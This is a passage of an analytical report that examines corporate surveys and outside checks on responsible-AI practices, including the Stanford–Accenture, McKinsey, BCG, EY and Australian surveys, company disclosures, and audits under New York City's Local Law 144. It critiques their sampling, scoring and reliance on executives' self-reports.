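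Accenture also reports that companies spending more than 10% of their AI budget on responsible AI are twice as likely to reach the top two stages of operational maturity. It presents this as a reason to invest, under the heading "direct impact". But with 42% of companies spending that much, this works out to roughly 10% of the bigger spenders and 5% of the others reaching those stages. The bigger spenders may also differ from the others in many other ways, and an executive who overstates the company's safeguards may overstate its spending too.

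A consulting company like Accenture benefits most when a survey finds that potential clients care about a problem and have started working on it but still need help. The published results closely match this, but that does not prove Accenture influenced them improperly. Stanford researchers helped design the questionnaire, the scoring rules are public, and the paper passed peer review.

Respondents had the opposite incentive, because they gained nothing by making their own companies look unprepared. The two incentives may partly offset each other in the overall level of responsible AI that the survey reports, though nobody knows by how much. But both could widen the reported gap between planning and execution. Senior executives who overrate the policies and training they oversee raise the organizational score, while a rule that gives no points for unfinished measures lowers the operational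 score.

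## What later surveys and outside checks show

Since 2024, executives have answered several other surveys about responsible AI, and a few researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on those private answers. The AI Index also changed partners, and its main business figures now come from surveys that Stanford runs with McKinsey.

### The McKinsey surveys in the AI Index

The next edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025), presented answers from 759 business leaders. They came from 38 countries and from fields such as law, engineering, risk and finance, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. Some worked for companies with less than $100 million in revenue. McKinsey rated each organization from level 1 (basic practices developed) to level 4 (a comprehensive programme fully running). The average was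 2.0, the level at which a company is still building the practices into its work.

Of the respondents, 66% also said cybersecurity was a relevant AI risk for their organization, and 53% said their organization was actively mitigating it. The corresponding shares were 57% and 38% for intellectual property, and 34% and 26% for fairness. So about four in five companies that saw a cybersecurity risk were doing something about it. This is fairly close to the 2024 survey, in which 90% of the companies that named security had at least one measure fully in place, though both figures set a low bar.

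Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the second round of the AI Index and McKinsey's joint survey. About 500 organizations answered between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Average maturity rose to 2.3, and the share of organizations with no responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11%. The main obstacles were gaps in knowledge and training (59%, up from 51%), limited budgets or resources (48%, up from 45%) and regulatory uncertainty (41%, up from 40%).

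The fall from 24% to 11% is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but a change in who answered could explain part of it. McKinsey describes the second group as people with direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. A company without any policy is less likely to employ such a person. The figure also comes from a question about the effects of responsible-AI policies, where "have not implemented" was one possible answer. The small rises in the budget and regulation figures are within the margin of error.

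The figures in the three yearly editions can't be read as a trend because they measure different things. Almost no companies had a complete set of measures in 2024, while 89% had policies two years later. A company with an AI policy and no tests counts as having a policy in McKinsey's survey but scores zero for operational maturity in the 2024 survey. McKinsey also included smaller companies, left out China and used a different scale.

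### The direct follow-up

Stanford and Accenture repeated the 2024 survey once, in January and February 2025, with 1,500 organizations and the same revenue threshold. Reuel reports that the share naming privacy as a risk rose from 51% to 65% and the share naming reliability from 45% to 59%. The share naming financial risks rose from 12% to 50%. The share naming breaches of the law rose from 29% to 56%, the second-largest increase on the chart, although it is missing from the text's list of notable changes. Executives may well have grown more worried, but the fourfold rise for financial risks in one year could also come from a change in the questionnaire or the sample.

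Organizational maturity advanced between the two rounds, but operational maturity lagged behind. The scoring rules make this result likely even if companies improve equally on both, because only the organizational score includes credit for unfinished work.

In 2024, 88% of respondents agreed that developers of foundation models would be responsible for mitigating all the risks. In the second round, respondents also had to choose between a statement giving responsibility for generative AI risks to the developers and one giving it to the users, and they split fairly evenly. Opinions may have shifted in a year, but more likely many people in 2024 agreed with a statement because it sounded reasonable.

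### How much depends on the question

Other surveys from 2025 give very different estimates of how many companies have a mature programme. The consulting company BCG and the journal MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,221 people in 70 countries. The accounting and consulting company PwC (2025) surveyed 310 business leaders in the United States.

| Survey | What counts as mature | Share of companies |
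|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Accenture, 2024 | top two of five levels of operational maturity | 6.8% |
| BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025 | "fully mature" framework | 25% |
| McKinsey, 2025–26 | level 3 or higher in strategy or governance | about 30% |
| PwC, 2025 | "strategic" or "embedded" stage | 61% |

The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain why the highest figure is nine times the lowest. The lowest comes from adding up answers about individual measures, while the highest comes from asking respondents which stage their own organization had reached.

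Survey results on failures vary even more. In both McKinsey surveys, 8% of organizations reported an AI incident, which the questionnaire defined as an event that led to harm such as injury, a breach of legal obligations or damage to property. In a survey by the accounting and consulting company EY (2025), 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, which included setbacks to sustainability goals.

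BCG's figures are more useful for tracking change over time, because it asked similar questions in 2022. The share of companies putting responsible AI into practice rose from 52% in 2022 to 85% in 2025, and the share with fully mature programmes rose from 16% to 25%. Fully mature programmes therefore made up 31% of all programmes in 2022 and 29% in 2025. BCG concludes that many companies are "chasing the label, not the substance". Another explanation is that many programmes were new, as nearly a third had existed for less than a year.

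### Whether executives judge their own companies correctly

In 2021, BCG tested how well executives judged their own responsible-AI programmes by surveying 1,034 organizations with at least 2,000 employees and $500 million in revenue. Executives first rated their programme as a whole, and 35% chose "fully implemented", 52% "partially implemented", 11% "principles defined" and 2% "no progress". They then answered 21 questions about particular practices. BCG used a statistical method to group the organizations by these answers into four stages: lagging (14%), developing (34%), advanced (31%) and leading (21%). It found that about 55% of organizations were less advanced than their executives believed.

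This tests consistency, because the same person gave both the rating and the 21 answers. An executive who exaggerated throughout would pass. The 55% also depends on how BCG matched the four ratings to the four stages, which it does not explain. Of the executives who chose "fully implemented", 54% overestimated their progress, and they make up 19% of the whole sample. The remaining 36 percentage points of the 55% must come from people who gave a lower rating, mostly "partially implemented". If BCG matched ratings and stages in order, an executive who called a "developing" programme "partially implemented" counted as overestimating it, although that rating seems fair.

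The 19% are therefore the clearest cases. By the same matching, about 5% of organizations were in the leading stage even though their executives had not rated the programme as fully implemented, so some underestimated their progress.

EY tested executives' knowledge by asking 975 top executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue to identify the appropriate controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. The same executives reported that their companies had implemented seven out of ten responsible-AI measures on average.

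EY's press release does not include the test questions, so their difficulty is hard to judge. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options would give 25%, so the questions probably had many options or required several correct choices. A company can also have good controls that its chief executive couldn't name, because specialists run them. But surveys like the one in 2024 rely on senior people to report whether such controls are in place everywhere, and someone who doesn't know which control fits which risk is an unreliable source for that.

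Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), part of a yearly survey, compares executives' confidence with the practices they report. The 418 respondents, all with influence over their organization's AI strategy, rated its performance from 0 to 10 and ticked which of 45 practices it had implemented. The gap was widest for human oversight. While 58% gave their organization at least 8 out of 10 for effective human control of AI, only 23% said their organization had special oversight measures for systems that learn or act autonomously, the practice Fifth Quadrant chose for comparison.

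That choice makes the gap look larger. The survey also asked about mechanisms that let people intervene in AI decisions, which are closer to what respondents had rated. Using that practice, which 37% had, reduces the gap from 35 points to 21. Fifth Quadrant also lists testing and monitoring among the largest gaps, at 33 points, but its own percentages give about 23. Even so, confidence exceeded implementation in all nine areas Fifth Quadrant compared. Both the ratings and the detailed answers are self-reported, so the comparison shows that executives give better overall ratings than their detailed answers support, but not whether those answers are true.

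### What companies disclose

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) draws on public documents, a different kind of evidence. It presents the first results of their AI Company Data Initiative, which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers mostly chose large companies, measured by market value and number of employees, and gave more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights.

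They collected each company's annual reports, sustainability reports, policies and web pages. A large language model used them to fill in a questionnaire on the company's AI governance. The model could record a practice only if a document stated it explicitly, and unclear cases counted as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

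| What companies disclosed | Share |
|---|---|
| AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any impact assessment of AI | 28% |
| Alignment with a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| Policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Formal registry of AI models | 2.7% |

One page gives the figure for governance frameworks as 28.7%, but the rest of the publication supports 13%. The 28.7% is probably the share of companies with impact assessments that also report a human-oversight policy.

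Companies may have responsible AI practices that they don't disclose. A bank may keep a complete internal registry of its models and never mention it in public, because few investors ask for one and competitors might learn from it. An AI strategy is good publicity. The much lower disclosure rate for registries than for strategies therefore reflects what companies like to publish as well as what they do. Larger companies were also more likely to disclose an AI strategy, at 60% of those worth at least $50 billion compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion.

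Disclosures do not prove that companies do what they say either, since nobody inspected the companies. But companies have more reason to be careful in an annual report than in a confidential questionnaire, because a false statement in the report can lead to trouble with investors or regulators.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited for race and gender bias every year. These employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

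The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out. An employer can conclude that its recruiters make the real decision, so the law doesn't cover its software. Outsiders can't distinguish between an employer with no tool, one with an exempt tool and one ignoring the law. The students may also have missed some reports. Finding them was often difficult and slow, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*.

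A later state audit suggests that at least some of the silence was non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company could account for several instances, and none of the 17 is a proven violation. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used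 AI, which is much the same problem the students faced.

Even a published audit does not prove that a tool is fair. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law doesn't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring process, and auditors decide what evidence to collect. For tools that score applicants, auditors must compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median.

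Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The two groups do equally well, so the audit finds no bias. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

### Comparison with the 2024 survey

The disclosure study supports the 2024 finding that companies are further along with strategies and oversight than with everyday safeguards. The 2024 scoring rules exaggerated this difference, and companies' preference for publishing good news probably exaggerated it in the disclosure study. Because the two studies have different sources of bias, their agreement is stronger evidence than another survey with the same scoring would be.

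In the 2024 survey, 79% of respondents said that their chief executive or board leads the work on responsible AI, but that probably overstates how many do. Only 40% of the companies in the disclosure study reported that the board or a committee oversees AI, and among those worth at least $50 billion, only about half reported a dedicated oversight body. Some companies surely have such oversight without mentioning it. But oversight is easy to disclose and makes a good impression, so not reporting it is stronger evidence of not having it than is the case for a model registry.

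The figures on individual measures may also be too high. In 2024, at least 43% of respondents chose "fully operationalized" for each data measure, including keeping datasets documented and traceable. In Australia, 30% said they had processes to trace where their AI data came from, even though "implemented" is an easier standard to meet than a requirement for all relevant systems. The Australian sample included much smaller organizations, and everyone answered the question, whether or not they considered data a risk. These differences don't affect comparisons within the Australian survey, where organizations with at least 1,000 employees had implemented an average of 16 of the 45 practices, or 36%.

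The 2024 survey is more likely to understate unfinished work, which its operational score doesn't count. In McKinsey's latest survey, 74% of organizations considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, and Stanford HAI reports that 71% were actively mitigating it. These figures are also self-reported. The outside checks can't settle the matter, because searching public documents and counting posted audits would both miss unpublished tests.
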